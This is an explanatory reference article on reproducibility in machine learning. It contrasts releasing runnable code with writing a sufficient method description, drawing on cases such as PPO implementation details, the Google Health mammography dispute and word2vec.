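# Reproducibility in machine-learning research: runnable code or a sufficient written method

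## What does it mean to reproduce a machine-learning result?

Reproducibility in machine learning is the extent to which other people can obtain a published result again. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples. In most machine-learning papers, researchers propose a method, run experiments on a computer and publish the scores. Readers who doubt a score, or who want to build on it, need a way to check it, but researchers disagree about what authors should provide for that purpose. Researchers have also used the words "reproducible" and "replicable" each with opposite meanings.

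### What lies behind a score

Suppose a paper presents a new method for training image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". It reports that a network trained with the new method labels 94% of the test images correctly, compared with 93% for the same network trained with the standard method. The paper describes the method, the training procedure, the data and the score in a few pages.

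The network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The program feeds in the training images in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The researchers then run the trained network on images not used in training, a stage called inference, and count the correct labels.

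A reader of the paper never sees much of what produced the 94%. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, breaks an image-classification experiment of this kind into the code for the method itself, the code that prepares the data (in his example by shifting, scaling, rotating and distorting the images), the settings, the script that runs the steps in order, the data, the hardware, and all the software that the authors did not write, from the operating system to the libraries. The trained weights and the logs of the run belong on the list too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computing conferences and journals, calls such things artefacts. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artefact as a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment itself generated. Here the word covers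 anything that authors release with a paper besides its text.

Authors often release only some of this. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe three common cases: no code, inference code with the trained weights, or code for both training and inference. With only the weights and the inference code, a reader of the invented paper could confirm that the network labels 94% of the images correctly, but would have to trust that the new training method produced it.

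Some of the choices behind a score look too small to mention. Many of these are hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained networks from the ResNet family on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. They used a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images and 200 passes through the data, and cut the learning rate to a tenth halfway through the run and again after three quarters. The deepest network, ResNet110, also needed a five-pass warm-up phase because it had difficulty converging at first. Suppose the network in the invented paper was trained with such a warm-up, but the text didn't mention it. A stranger who followed the text exactly might get a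 network that hardly learns, without knowing why. Leaving out a choice on which a paper's result depends is called underspecification.

Chance also affects results. A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a given number, the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. Coakley and Gundersen trained each model 100 times, changing only the seed, with the software set to repeat its calculations exactly. ResNet110 averaged 93.56% on CIFAR-10, and its best and worst runs were 1.03 points apart. For the smaller ResNet56, the gap was 3.19 points, three times the improvement reported in the invented paper. Language model results also vary with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed, keeping the data, the recipe and a benchmark of 1,000 questions fixed. The scores moved about twice as much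 as the 3.4 points either way expected from the choice of questions.

Results can also vary with the software and hardware, because a different library version or graphics chip may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Coakley and Gundersen cite work by Pham and colleagues in which such differences alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, put all this into one line. They study how AI agents (language models that work through a long task by themselves, writing and running code) repeat published experiments. For an attempt that gives the score Y, they write

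Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the score to expect on average from a faithful run of the specified experiment, D is the shift that comes from departing from the specification, and ε is the variation left to chance. The published 94% is itself one observation and may lie above or below μ. Repeating the run many times averages out ε and leaves D where it was, so a stranger with the wrong learning rate can be wrong very consistently.

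So "the same result" needs a tolerance. Wang and colleagues take the mean and standard deviation of five careful reference runs. A new score counts as compatible if it lies within about 3.04 standard deviations of the mean or within 1% of it, whichever is wider. If the mean is 94% and the runs vary as little as those of ResNet110 (a standard deviation of 0.17 points), the 1% rule applies, and any score from 93.06% to 94.94% is compatible. If they vary as much as those of ResNet56 (0.61 points), the range widens to about 92.1% to 95.9%. That range includes the standard method's 93%, so a compatible score would not distinguish the new method from the standard one.

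### Three ways to check the 94%

Rerunning an experiment means running the authors' own code on their data to see whether it gives the published result. If the paper reports 94% and the rerun also gives 94%, the release is complete and the code does produce that number. The match doesn't establish whether the code is correct or does what the text describes. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention code that trains on the test data, and rerunning such code would reproduce the inflated score. If the code crashes because of a missing file or an outdated library, the problem is with the release and is no evidence against the method. It is more serious if the code runs and consistently gives 91% across seeds. In that case, the 94% came from other code or other settings, or the authors picked the best of several attempts.

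Reimplementing a method means writing new code from the paper's description, without using the authors' code, and checking whether it gives the reported result. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) treats this as narrower and harder than rerunning a released package. Success shows that the description is sufficient, meaning complete enough for a competent stranger to reimplement the method and obtain the main result. It also makes a bug in the original code an unlikely source of the score, because a second programmer would have to make the same mistake. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report on a NeurIPS conference programme that encouraged authors to release code. They still see significant value in reimplementing an algorithm from its description, because people who reuse released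 code can repeat its mistakes.

A failed reimplementation is hard to interpret. The paper may omit a detail such as the warm-up phase, the person reimplementing the method may have made a mistake, the original code may differ from the description, or the reported result may have come from a lucky seed. If several independent attempts fail, a mistake in reimplementation becomes a less likely explanation, but it remains unclear which of the others is correct.

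An independent test is a different experiment that tests the same scientific claim, in this example that the new method trains better classifiers than the standard one. A tester might take another kind of network and a collection of satellite photographs, train it both ways and compare the results. Nobody would expect 94% again, since the test is whether the new method does better than the standard one. If it does, the claim holds beyond one data set and one body of code. If it does worse, the claim is false or narrower than the authors thought, although their 94% may be genuine. To mark this difference, Gundersen uses "reproduce" only for experiments and holds that theories and hypotheses can only be corroborated. In his example, other researchers have obtained the low error rates of deep networks on vision benchmarks many times, but people still dispute the claim of superhuman performance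 based on them.

### Two words with opposite meanings

*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 paper from the group of Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford. Claerbout wanted colleagues to be able to rerun the work behind a finished article and regenerate every figure with a single command. In 2006 the biostatistician Roger Peng and his colleagues used "replication" to mean independent investigators confirming a finding with their own data and methods.

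According to Barba, Drummond's machine-learning workshop paper *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009) was the first work to swap the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability". Drummond wrote that "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", and he thought replicability, which in this sense means a rerun, was not worth having. Barba finds the swap arbitrary. Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018) defends Drummond's choice of words because analytical chemists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories with different equipment, but it does not defend his low opinion of released code.

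In 2016 ACM introduced badges for papers whose results others had confirmed, using terms from the science of measurement. It defined replicability as obtaining the result with the authors' artefacts and reproducibility as obtaining it with independently developed ones. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two terms, on the advice of a standards body, to match usage in other sciences. ACM did not change documents that already carried badges, so the label on an older paper has the older meaning.

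Some researchers have used the terms both ways. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), Raff and Farris use "reproducibility" for an independent team's recreation of the same qualitative results, and "replication" for the use of code to get them. Both also co-wrote *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), which builds on ACM's terms and reverses the two meanings. In 2022 Raff and Farris wrote that work which others can replicate but not reproduce is "at best, ineffective science", meaning a method whose code runs but which nobody can rebuild. Under the 2024 definitions, the same sentence would apply to a method that others had rebuilt from scratch but whose code no longer ran.

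| Source | Word for a rerun | Word for a reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| Drummond, 2009 | replicability | reproducibility (also covers an independent test) |
| ACM's 2016 rules, as Plesser quotes them | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |
| Pineau and colleagues, 2020 | reproducible | robust |
| Raff and Farris, 2022 | replication | reproducibility |
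| Raff and colleagues, 2024 | reproducibility | replicability |

Researchers also use "reproducibility" for matters that have little to do with checking one paper. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 whose authors presented them as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them into eight topics by main concern.

| Topic | Question, put to the invented paper | Share of papers |
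|---|---|---|
| Model selection | How can one decide reliably that the new method beats the old one? | 19.8% |
| Reproducibility | Does another team get 94% with the authors' code and data? | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Does another team get a matching result with its own code or data? | 15.8% |
| Incentives | What moves researchers to work rigorously, or not to? | 13.9% |
| Repeatability | Do the authors get 94% again with their own code and data? | 12.9% |
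| Maintainability | Does the result survive years of changes in code, data and libraries? | 12.9% |
| Adaptability | Does the original code do similarly well on new data? | 4.0% |
| Label and data quality | Are the labels on the images right? | 4.0% |

Only about a third of these papers concern another team's attempt to get a published result. Raff and colleagues see repeatability, reproducibility and replicability as increasingly difficult, since if outsiders cannot get the result with the authors' code, there is no special reason to expect it from new code. The order is not strict, because a missing library can prevent people from rerunning the code even when the paper fully describes the method.

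Some writers have tried to avoid the confusion by adding adjectives to "reproducibility". Plesser recommends a scheme by Goodman and colleagues, who distinguish methods, results and inferential reproducibility. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) distinguishes dependent reproducibility, with the original code and data, from independent reproducibility, with a new implementation. For brevity, this reference uses the plain verbs "rerun" and "reimplement", whichever terms a source uses.

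### Three positions

Some researchers hold that a paper must come with code that runs, so that anyone can rerun the experiment. Others hold that the text alone must describe the method well enough for a competent stranger to reimplement it without seeing the original code.

A third view is that code mandates, which require authors to provide their code in order to publish, can reward good engineering over scientific insight.

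## Why might a paper have to come with code that runs?

The demand for code began with researchers who could not repeat their own work. In the mid-1980s, Claerbout's group at Stanford computed images of the earth's interior from seismic recordings. Its members noticed that a few months after finishing a project, they usually could not redo their own computations "without considerable agony", as Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout (2000) recall in *Making Scientific Computations Reproducible*.

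In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) described how their group made its figures reproducible. Authors attached a button to a figure's caption, and pressing it ran the programs on the data and redrew the figure. To check a whole report, someone ran one command to delete the reproducible figures and another to rebuild them, then looked for any that were missing. They wrote that this no longer took an expert because "a clerk can do it". One progress report had 246 illustrations, 165 of them with buttons. The group labelled work that relied on proprietary software or unusual hardware "nonreproducible". Claerbout and Karrenbach judged the extra effort to be little more than systematic filing.

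Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, thought this grossly understated the effort, but they adopted the idea. They were releasing a free library of more than 700 files for wavelets, which are mathematical functions used to break signals and images into components, and the library could regenerate the figures in their group's articles. They turned Claerbout's idea into the slogan that an article about computational science is "not the scholarship itself, it is merely advertising of the scholarship". For them, the scholarship was the complete software and the instructions that produced the figures. They compared publishing computed results without the software to announcing a theorem without its proof.

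They wrote that one can never require researchers to publish their code, but they believed that those who did would do better science.

### Choices that prose leaves out

Buckheit and Donoho tell a story, combined from two true incidents, of a researcher who wanted to try a method from a wavelet paper but couldn't find the settings in the text. He asked the author, who had forgotten which settings produced the nice picture in the article, had failed to recover them, and had thought it best to leave the paper vague. A program can't omit settings this way, because it won't run until each one has a value, whether the author typed it or a library supplied a default. The code behind a figure therefore records even the choices its author didn't notice making.

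Reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, shows most clearly how much a reader loses without that record. A typical test is a simulated robot that earns points for moving forward. Suppose a paper describes a new learning algorithm for such a robot but leaves five choices unstated, each with three plausible options.

| Unstated choice | Plausible options |
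|---|---|
| Scaling of the rewards | none; multiply by 0.1; divide by a running standard deviation |
| Cutting off extreme rewards | none; at ±5; at ±10 |
| Units in each layer of the network | 64, 64; 100, 50, 25; 400, 300 |
| Function that each unit applies to its input | tanh; ReLU; leaky ReLU |
| Learning rate over the run | constant; falling steadily; cut in steps |

These options combine into 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 configurations. Running each with five seeds takes 1,215 runs, or about seven weeks of non-stop computing at one hour a run. A reader who has the code can get its average over five seeds in five hours.

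A competent stranger could avoid trying all 243 configurations by starting from the conventional options and changing one choice at a time, which takes 11 configurations and 55 runs. That shortcut is safe only if the choices act independently. Scores also vary with the seed, so a wrong configuration among the 243 may land near the published score by luck, and she would not know it was wrong.

Most of the options in the table come from two studies of how much such choices matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) compared three existing implementations of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that changes the robot's behaviour in small, controlled steps. They ran each implementation with the same hyperparameters and five seeds. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. The gap between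 the best and the worst is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the implementation that had scored 205 did best, scoring 2,828 while the others scored 2,674 and 1,303. The three programs differed in details that authors often leave out of their papers.

The choices also interact. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO, a network with two layers of 64 units scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units scored −1,180. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network may need a different learning rate or different limits on each step. If so, a search that changes one setting at a time could miss a combination that works.

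Henderson and colleagues ran one configuration ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a similar gap between two algorithms might come from the seeds alone. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

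Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO beats TRPO. In the standard PPO code, they found nine changes besides clipping, the usual explanation, that the PPO paper described barely or not at all. These included reward scaling, cutting off extreme rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. Clipping means that PPO's objective gives no further credit once the ratio between an action's likelihood under the new behaviour and under the old one has moved by more than a set amount, 20% in these experiments.

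The researchers first switched four of PPO's nine extra changes on and off in all 16 combinations, using five seeds and searching for the best learning rate for each combination. Testing all nine this way would have taken 512 combinations, which was too many to run. They then added the extra changes to TRPO and removed them from PPO, and averaged each result over at least 80 training runs.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
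|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extra changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extra changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the extra changes raised PPO's score by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised the score by only 2% with the changes and 5% without them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the changes beat PPO. On all three robots, PPO with well-chosen extra changes but no clipping outscored PPO with only clipping. So omitting the changes from the written method made PPO hard to reimplement and also led readers to credit the wrong part of the method.

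*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) extended the inquiry to more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated tasks. It found that the initial distribution of actions, meaning how the robot tends to move before it has learned anything, was surprisingly important, though few authors would think to report it.

All this evidence is at least six years old, and reinforcement learning is unusually sensitive to such details. In 2026 Hicsonmez and colleagues described the same kind of omission in computer vision, though they relied on their own experience and gave no count. They write that page limits push details out of papers and into code, and that some tricks appear in neither. In semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, they have seen teams raise a benchmark score by averaging the predictions of several models, or the predictions for several altered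 copies of each image, and hardly mention it.

Engstrom and colleagues found the nine changes by reading released code. They described all nine in about a page of sentences and formulas, so the PPO authors could have done the same, and a written method could have been enough. But authors who don't know which of their choices matter can't be relied on to list the right ones, and the code contains them all. Henderson and colleagues ask for both a full account of the implementation details and the code packaged with the publication.

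### Checking a result and finding its mistakes

Code makes a result easier to check even when the paper omits nothing. Pineau and colleagues compare code to a mathematical proof, since verifying a result with the original code or proof is much easier than producing either from scratch. They give the example of Fermat's last theorem, whose proof took mathematicians more than three centuries to find and far less time to check. The comparison fits reading the code better than rerunning it, because a rerun can match the reported result even if the program doesn't do what the authors claim.

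Reading the code also helps when something goes wrong. Buckheit and Donoho describe a student who keeps telling his professor that an idea doesn't work. The idea may be wrong, the program may contain a mistake, the parameters may be badly chosen, or the plots may show the wrong aspect of the problem. Days of conversation do not settle which. If the professor can enter the student's computing environment, she can read the program, change the parameters and draw a different plot. A stranger whose reimplementation has failed is in the professor's position, but usually works at a different university from whoever wrote the original code.

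Without code, a disagreement over whether a result can be reproduced can go unresolved. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) describe an exchange in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Loosli and Canu reported that they could not reproduce the results of a paper by Tsang and Kwok, who stood by their results and blamed the difference on the operating system. Sonnenburg and colleagues call this unsatisfactory. With the original program, a third person could have run it on both systems to test that explanation.

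Sonnenburg and colleagues also expect openness to expose bugs, quoting the open-source saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Even careful researchers need this help; Engstrom and colleagues thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their own first implementation of PPO and TRPO. But it works only if people look at the code. When Pineau and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS 2019 reviewers, 5,298 responses reported that code was available, 2,255 that the reviewer had looked at it, and 1,315 that it had been useful. Most checking, if it happens at all, comes after publication, when other people start to use the code, and some of them will copy its mistakes.

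Requiring code may also deter fraud, which Sonnenburg and colleagues argue is easier to detect when all the code for an experiment is public. They are equally interested in a milder habit, in which researchers improve a new algorithm's results by lowering the learning rate or restarting with another seed whenever a run goes badly, then leave this out of the paper. They suggest that this vagueness makes a paper easier to publish.

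Worry about fabricated results has grown because language models can now write a plausible paper about experiments that nobody ran. They can also write plausible code, but if that code produces the invented score from real data, either the method works or the code contains a trick that a reader can find.

### Building on other people's work

Published code lets other researchers reuse a method, which matters even when nobody doubts the results. According to Sonnenburg and colleagues, reimplementing a complex method can take months, so work on it often stays with the few groups that already have a program, and newcomers either write their own or ignore the method. For kernel methods, a family of techniques prominent at the time, they listed ten improvements, each well established on its own, but knew of no publication that had tested more than three together. It was therefore unclear whether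 the gains would add up or whether several of the improvements solved the same problem.

Some researchers object that people understand an algorithm only by writing it themselves. Sonnenburg and colleagues agree about the method being studied, but nobody rewrites the sorting routines and linear algebra it relies on.

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, makes a much larger claim for reuse than he did in his article with Buckheit 28 years earlier. He attributes the recent speed of progress in AI to three practices that machine-learning researchers combine: sharing data, sharing code that others can re-execute exactly, and competing on public tasks with a fixed measure of success and a leaderboard. A researcher can download another team's whole experiment, rerun it and start modifying it within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". He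 thinks other techniques could have done what deep learning did if researchers had worked on them in the same way and with the same investment. He has also become more critical of research articles, and describes papers in the field as "highly stereotyped press releases" for the artefacts.

If Donoho is right, withholding code slows down a whole field as well as one paper's readers. Progress seems to him notably slower in fields that have only two of the three practices of sharing code, sharing data and using leaderboards. He does not measure this, and he acknowledges that machine learning also had enormous investment and a vast increase in computing power over the same years. The comparison also does not separate the effect of sharing code from the effects of the other two practices. A journal published his article in 2024 with 16 discussions, which *19 ways of looking at data science at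 the singularity* (2024) lists. Barba titled hers *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction*.

Sonnenburg and colleagues also concede that hard evidence comparing open and proprietary software is extremely difficult to obtain, and they base their case on moral, ethical and social grounds.

Authors must also provide more for reuse than for checking. Ong, who wrote the 2007 paper with Sonnenburg, made this point in *Nature Editorial about Open Science* (2012), responding to a *Nature* article that called for the release of source code for reproducibility. Ong argued that open source provides more than reproducibility needs. To check a result, a reader must be able to read and run the program, but a licence to change it and pass it on is needed only to build on it.

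### The dispute over a breast-cancer system

In January 2020 *Nature* published a paper by McKinney and colleagues at Google Health on an AI system that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast-cancer screening. They reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations other than those it was trained on. They did not release the training code, which they said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They said their supplementary description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with non-proprietary libraries.

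That October the journal printed a reply by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. The signatories included the statisticians Robert Tibshirani and Trevor Hastie, and Joelle Pineau, who had led the NeurIPS programme. They argued that a text can hide how complex a deep-learning model is, and that small differences in code can change the results markedly. They then examined the description.

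The system consists of three networks, which McKinney and colleagues call the breast, lesion and case models. For each one, Haibe-Kains and colleagues looked for six basic settings: the learning rate, its schedule, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights to reduce errors), its momentum, the batch size and the length of training. Of the 16 settings that applied across the three models, eight were missing and one was unclear. The text omitted the learning rate, schedule, momentum and training length for the lesion model, and the learning rate, schedule, optimiser and training length for the case model. It also left out how the training program randomly altered the images.

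With three plausible options for each missing setting, the lesion model has 81 possible configurations, and so does the case model. Someone reproducing the work would have 162 configurations to try if the two models could be tuned separately, or 6,561 if the best settings for one depended on the other.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues also responded to the reasons for withholding code and data. Even if the code could not run outside Google, the company could have published it for others to read, with a small artificial data set to show how the training worked. Software containers, which package a program with everything it depends on, could have solved much of the problem of internal tooling. Privacy did not justify withholding the code, and where patients' images had to stay private, the authors could have released the system's predictions and the correct labels so others could redo the statistics,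 or let a few independent investigators see the data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that the omissions had turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology", which is close to the 1995 slogan about advertising.

McKinney and colleagues answered the letter in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). They agreed that transparency matters but maintained that their written description was sufficient. They also wrote that releasing the data widely considerably changes the balance of risk and benefit for patients, so institutions must take care about how and when they do it. That is why large sets of medical images with breast-cancer outcomes are rarely open to everyone.

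The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The risk to patients is a good reason to restrict the images, though Haibe-Kains and colleagues had already suggested ways to address it, but it doesn't justify leaving out a learning rate. The list of gaps is strong evidence that Google's original text was insufficient. However, Haibe-Kains and colleagues did not try to reimplement the system, so they could not say how close a skilled team would have come by guessing the missing details.

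### Reasons for withholding code

When NeurIPS drew up its code policy, Pineau and colleagues met objections, including that some data sets are confidential, especially in medicine and finance. They suggest that authors add results on a public data set, so that outsiders can at least check whether the method works there. Outsiders still can't check the main result, which may be the one that doctors or banks care about.

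Proprietary software is a weaker excuse for withholding code, because even code that outsiders can't run records the settings, which are most of what the omission argument requires. By 1992, Claerbout's group had a modest solution for figures that depended on proprietary software, which was to publish them labelled as nonreproducible.

Some experiments cost too much for a reviewer to repeat even with the code. Pineau and colleagues respond that other teams reproduced the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months, but those teams had large budgets. A better answer is that high cost makes the code more useful, because a reader who can afford only one run cannot search through 243 configurations to find the right one.

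Hicsonmez and colleagues are unconvinced by two common reasons for not releasing code, that the authors had no time to tidy it and that its developer has left. If the code is a mess, they suspect that the results are too. Companies also withhold code for legal or security reasons, or to slow down their competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues respond that if the paper contains enough to reimplement the method, the company gains only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value.

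The case for requiring code is weaker when the code could be misused. If a program could help an attacker, withholding it may be worthwhile even if it gives defenders only a little more time. Advocates of code can't easily dismiss that delay as trivial, because they argue that reimplementation takes a long time, and code would save a malicious reader the same work as an honest one. This argument applies only to methods that are dangerous in themselves, which excludes most papers, and for dangerous methods it is also a reason to leave details out of the text.

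For code that must stay private, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit the logs of their runs, the model's outputs, and the short program that computes the score from those outputs. Five experienced reviewers who tried checking scores with the outputs and the program needed about 5 minutes for a simple script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. This check catches mistakes in calculating and reporting a score, but an author could still forge the outputs.

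## Why might a paper's text have to be enough on its own?

By 2008, few people had opposed calls for researchers to release their code. At a workshop that year on open-source machine-learning software, most participants seemed to agree that authors should submit everything needed to regenerate their results. Chris Drummond, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, found almost nobody who disagreed, and in 2009 he set out to argue against the idea.

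### Drummond's argument

Drummond took issue with the 2007 paper by Sonnenburg and colleagues, which said that sharing the full code would make experiments easy to reproduce. His argument has three premises:

1. Experiments matter because they support ideas. Researchers end up accepting the idea, and the particular experiment and its score matter much less.
2. If a second experiment agrees with the first, it supports the idea more strongly the more it differs from the first.
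3. A rerun keeps the same software, data and settings, so it differs from the first experiment as little as possible.

A rerun therefore supports the idea less than any other way of repeating the work. When a reader of Drummond's short online version asked for an example from machine learning, Drummond chose semi-supervised learning, the idea that a classifier can improve by training on unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. He replied that rerunning an early experiment would add no support for that idea, but trying other algorithms on other data sets would.

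He judged reruns not worth having, which doesn't follow merely from their being the weakest option. He therefore added that although a rerun can show that the authors did what they reported, this matters mainly for catching fraud, which he thought too rare to justify the work of collecting and reviewing artefacts. This step is less secure than the rest of his argument, because a rerun can also expose a missing file, a lucky seed or an honest slip in copying a number, none of which is fraud. Sonnenburg replied under the post that he often had a hard time just getting published results to come out again.

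Drummond's argument implies that a paper's text has to explain the idea being tested, though he did not say how authors should write their papers. Anyone who designs a different experiment to test an idea has to know what the idea is and which parts of the original work it depends on. A program doesn't mark those parts, and the line that makes the method work looks much like the line that names the output file.

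### The speed of light

Drummond's example of good scientific practice is the discovery that light takes time to travel. He took the story from MacKay and Oldford (2000), in *Scientific Method, Statistical Method and the Speed of Light*. The Danish astronomer Ole Rømer timed eclipses of Io, a moon that passes through Jupiter's shadow every 42 and a half hours. The eclipses came later than expected as the earth moved away from Jupiter and earlier as it approached. In November 1676 Io reappeared about ten minutes late, and Rømer argued that its light had had further to travel. (Drummond dates this to 1671, when Rømer had only begun observing.)

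Giovanni Domenico Cassini, the leading astronomer at the Paris Observatory, did not accept the explanation. He thought Jupiter's orbit and the motion of its moons might account for the delays. In 1729 James Bradley reported that the stars shift slightly over a year, which made sense if the earth was moving and light had a finite speed. After that nearly everyone accepted the explanation. In 1809 Jean-Baptiste Joseph Delambre worked out a more accurate speed from 150 years of eclipse records.

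| Astronomer | What he used | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Rømer, 1676 | eclipses of Io | 214,000 |
| Bradley, 1729 | yearly shift of the stars | 301,000 |
| Delambre, 1809 | eclipses of Jupiter's moons | 300,300 |
| Modern value | | 299,792 |

The story fits the first premise well. Rømer's figure was 29% too low, so nobody reproduced his number, but his idea survived. Another season of timing Io would not have settled the matter, because it would have shown Cassini the same delay, and he disputed only its cause.

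The second premise needs a qualification. A new experiment has to rule out the explanation a sceptic prefers, and a small change is sometimes enough. Bradley's evidence was powerful because it came from the stars, which have nothing to do with the orbits of Jupiter's moons, so Cassini's explanations could not apply to it. Repeating Rømer's experiment in another city, with another telescope and clock, would have changed a good deal without addressing Cassini's objection. In machine learning, a sceptic who suspects a lucky seed needs only new seeds, with everything else the same.

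Drummond also left out work that fits his conclusion less well. In 1694 Edmond Halley re-examined existing observations, including some of Cassini's own. According to *Cassini, Rømer and the Velocity of Light* (Bobis and Lequeux, 2008), he found that the irregularities in the third and fourth moons were much smaller than Cassini supposed and were compatible with Rømer's idea. This answered Cassini's main objection, that the other moons did not show the same delay, and Halley could answer it because he had the data. Before Bradley, English astronomers were much more willing than the French to accept the idea. Delambre, whom Drummond counts among those who reproduced Rømer's result, also depended on other people's records, and he was working 80 years after the dispute had ended.

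Rømer's text was not enough on its own either. Fabricius (2019) reports in *Paris 1676* that the paper filled three small pages, and the physicist Christiaan Huygens, who liked the idea, had to get further details from Rømer by letter.

The largest difference from machine learning is that astronomers already trusted the observation. Fabricius reports that Rømer and his colleague Jean Picard separately timed Io's reappearance on 9 November 1676, and that their times were about two minutes apart. Anyone with a good telescope and a clock could watch the same moon. A reader who doubts that a network scored 94% has no similar independent observation to check it against.

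In a later paper, Drummond argued that scientists really want to be able to retest a hypothesis. The blogger Neuroskeptic, replying in *Is Reproducibility Really Central to Science?*, agrees that several different experiments give the strongest support. But if nobody can get any of the individual results again, Neuroskeptic argues, the experiments give no support, and a model built on them is "a house built on sand".

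### Why withhold code?

In 2022 Raff and Farris turned Drummond's position into an axiom: work that others can rerun but not rebuild is at best ineffective science. They argue that people do not understand how a method works, or know whether its claims are true, until they can rebuild it. The history of PPO gives this some support, since people could run its code and still credit its success to the wrong part of the method.

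Someone can accept the axiom and still want every paper to come with code, because the axiom rules out insufficient descriptions but allows code to be released alongside a good one. Raff and Farris therefore need a further claim, that withholding code leads to better descriptions. They argue that if a paper has no code, anyone who wants to use its method has to reimplement it, and those who fail don't use or cite it. Over time, in their view, the methods that spread are those that strangers have managed to rebuild, so authors who want readers must explain their methods properly. They also argue that people who rebuild a method come to understand it better than they would by downloading the code.

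They accept that released code spreads a working method faster, and they do not say that papers without code are usually better. They are also unsure how anyone could design a good experiment to test the claim. Their evidence is indirect. In Raff's attempt to rebuild 255 papers, covered in the next section, 36% of the papers failed although many had code.

The mechanism can fail in several ways. A reader who can't rebuild a method may ignore it, and then nobody learns anything. Sonnenburg and colleagues said newcomers ignored complex methods for this reason. Readers who fail may blame themselves and never tell the authors. The process also favours methods that are easy to rebuild, which are not always the most important. Authors may withhold code without explaining more, as McKinney and colleagues did with their breast-cancer system.

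### word2vec

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a program that learns from a large body of text to represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google released it in 2013 along with papers describing the method, and researchers began using it immediately.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe the version that most people use, skip-gram with negative sampling. The program moves through the text, takes a word such as "dog", and pairs it with a word that occurs near it, such as "barked". It also draws a few random words, such as "tax" and "violin". It then adjusts the vectors to increase

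log σ(v′(barked) · v(dog)) + log σ(−v′(tax) · v(dog)) + log σ(−v′(violin) · v(dog))

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the program for giving "dog" and its real neighbour vectors that point the same way, and the other two reward it for pushing the vector for "dog" away from those of the random words.

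Raff and Farris write that, to their knowledge, nobody has independently rebuilt the work of Mikolov and his colleagues, because those who studied it used the released code or direct translations of it. They say it took six years for anyone to document publicly that the code performs different steps from those the paper describes. They argue that the field might have been healthier if Mikolov and his colleagues had never released the code, because other people's failures to reproduce the work would have forced them to re-examine the paper.

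Their source for the six years is a blog post by Siddharth Bhat, *Everything you know about word2vec is wrong* (2019). Bhat spent two months trying to rebuild word2vec from the paper and could not reach its scores. When he read the C program, he found that it keeps two vectors for every word, one for when the word is in focus and one for when it appears as a neighbour. The first set starts as random numbers and the second as zeros. The program updates the focus word's vector only after processing the real neighbour and all the random words. Bhat concluded that the algorithm in the paper was fabricated and doesn't work, and decided to read the source code first in future.

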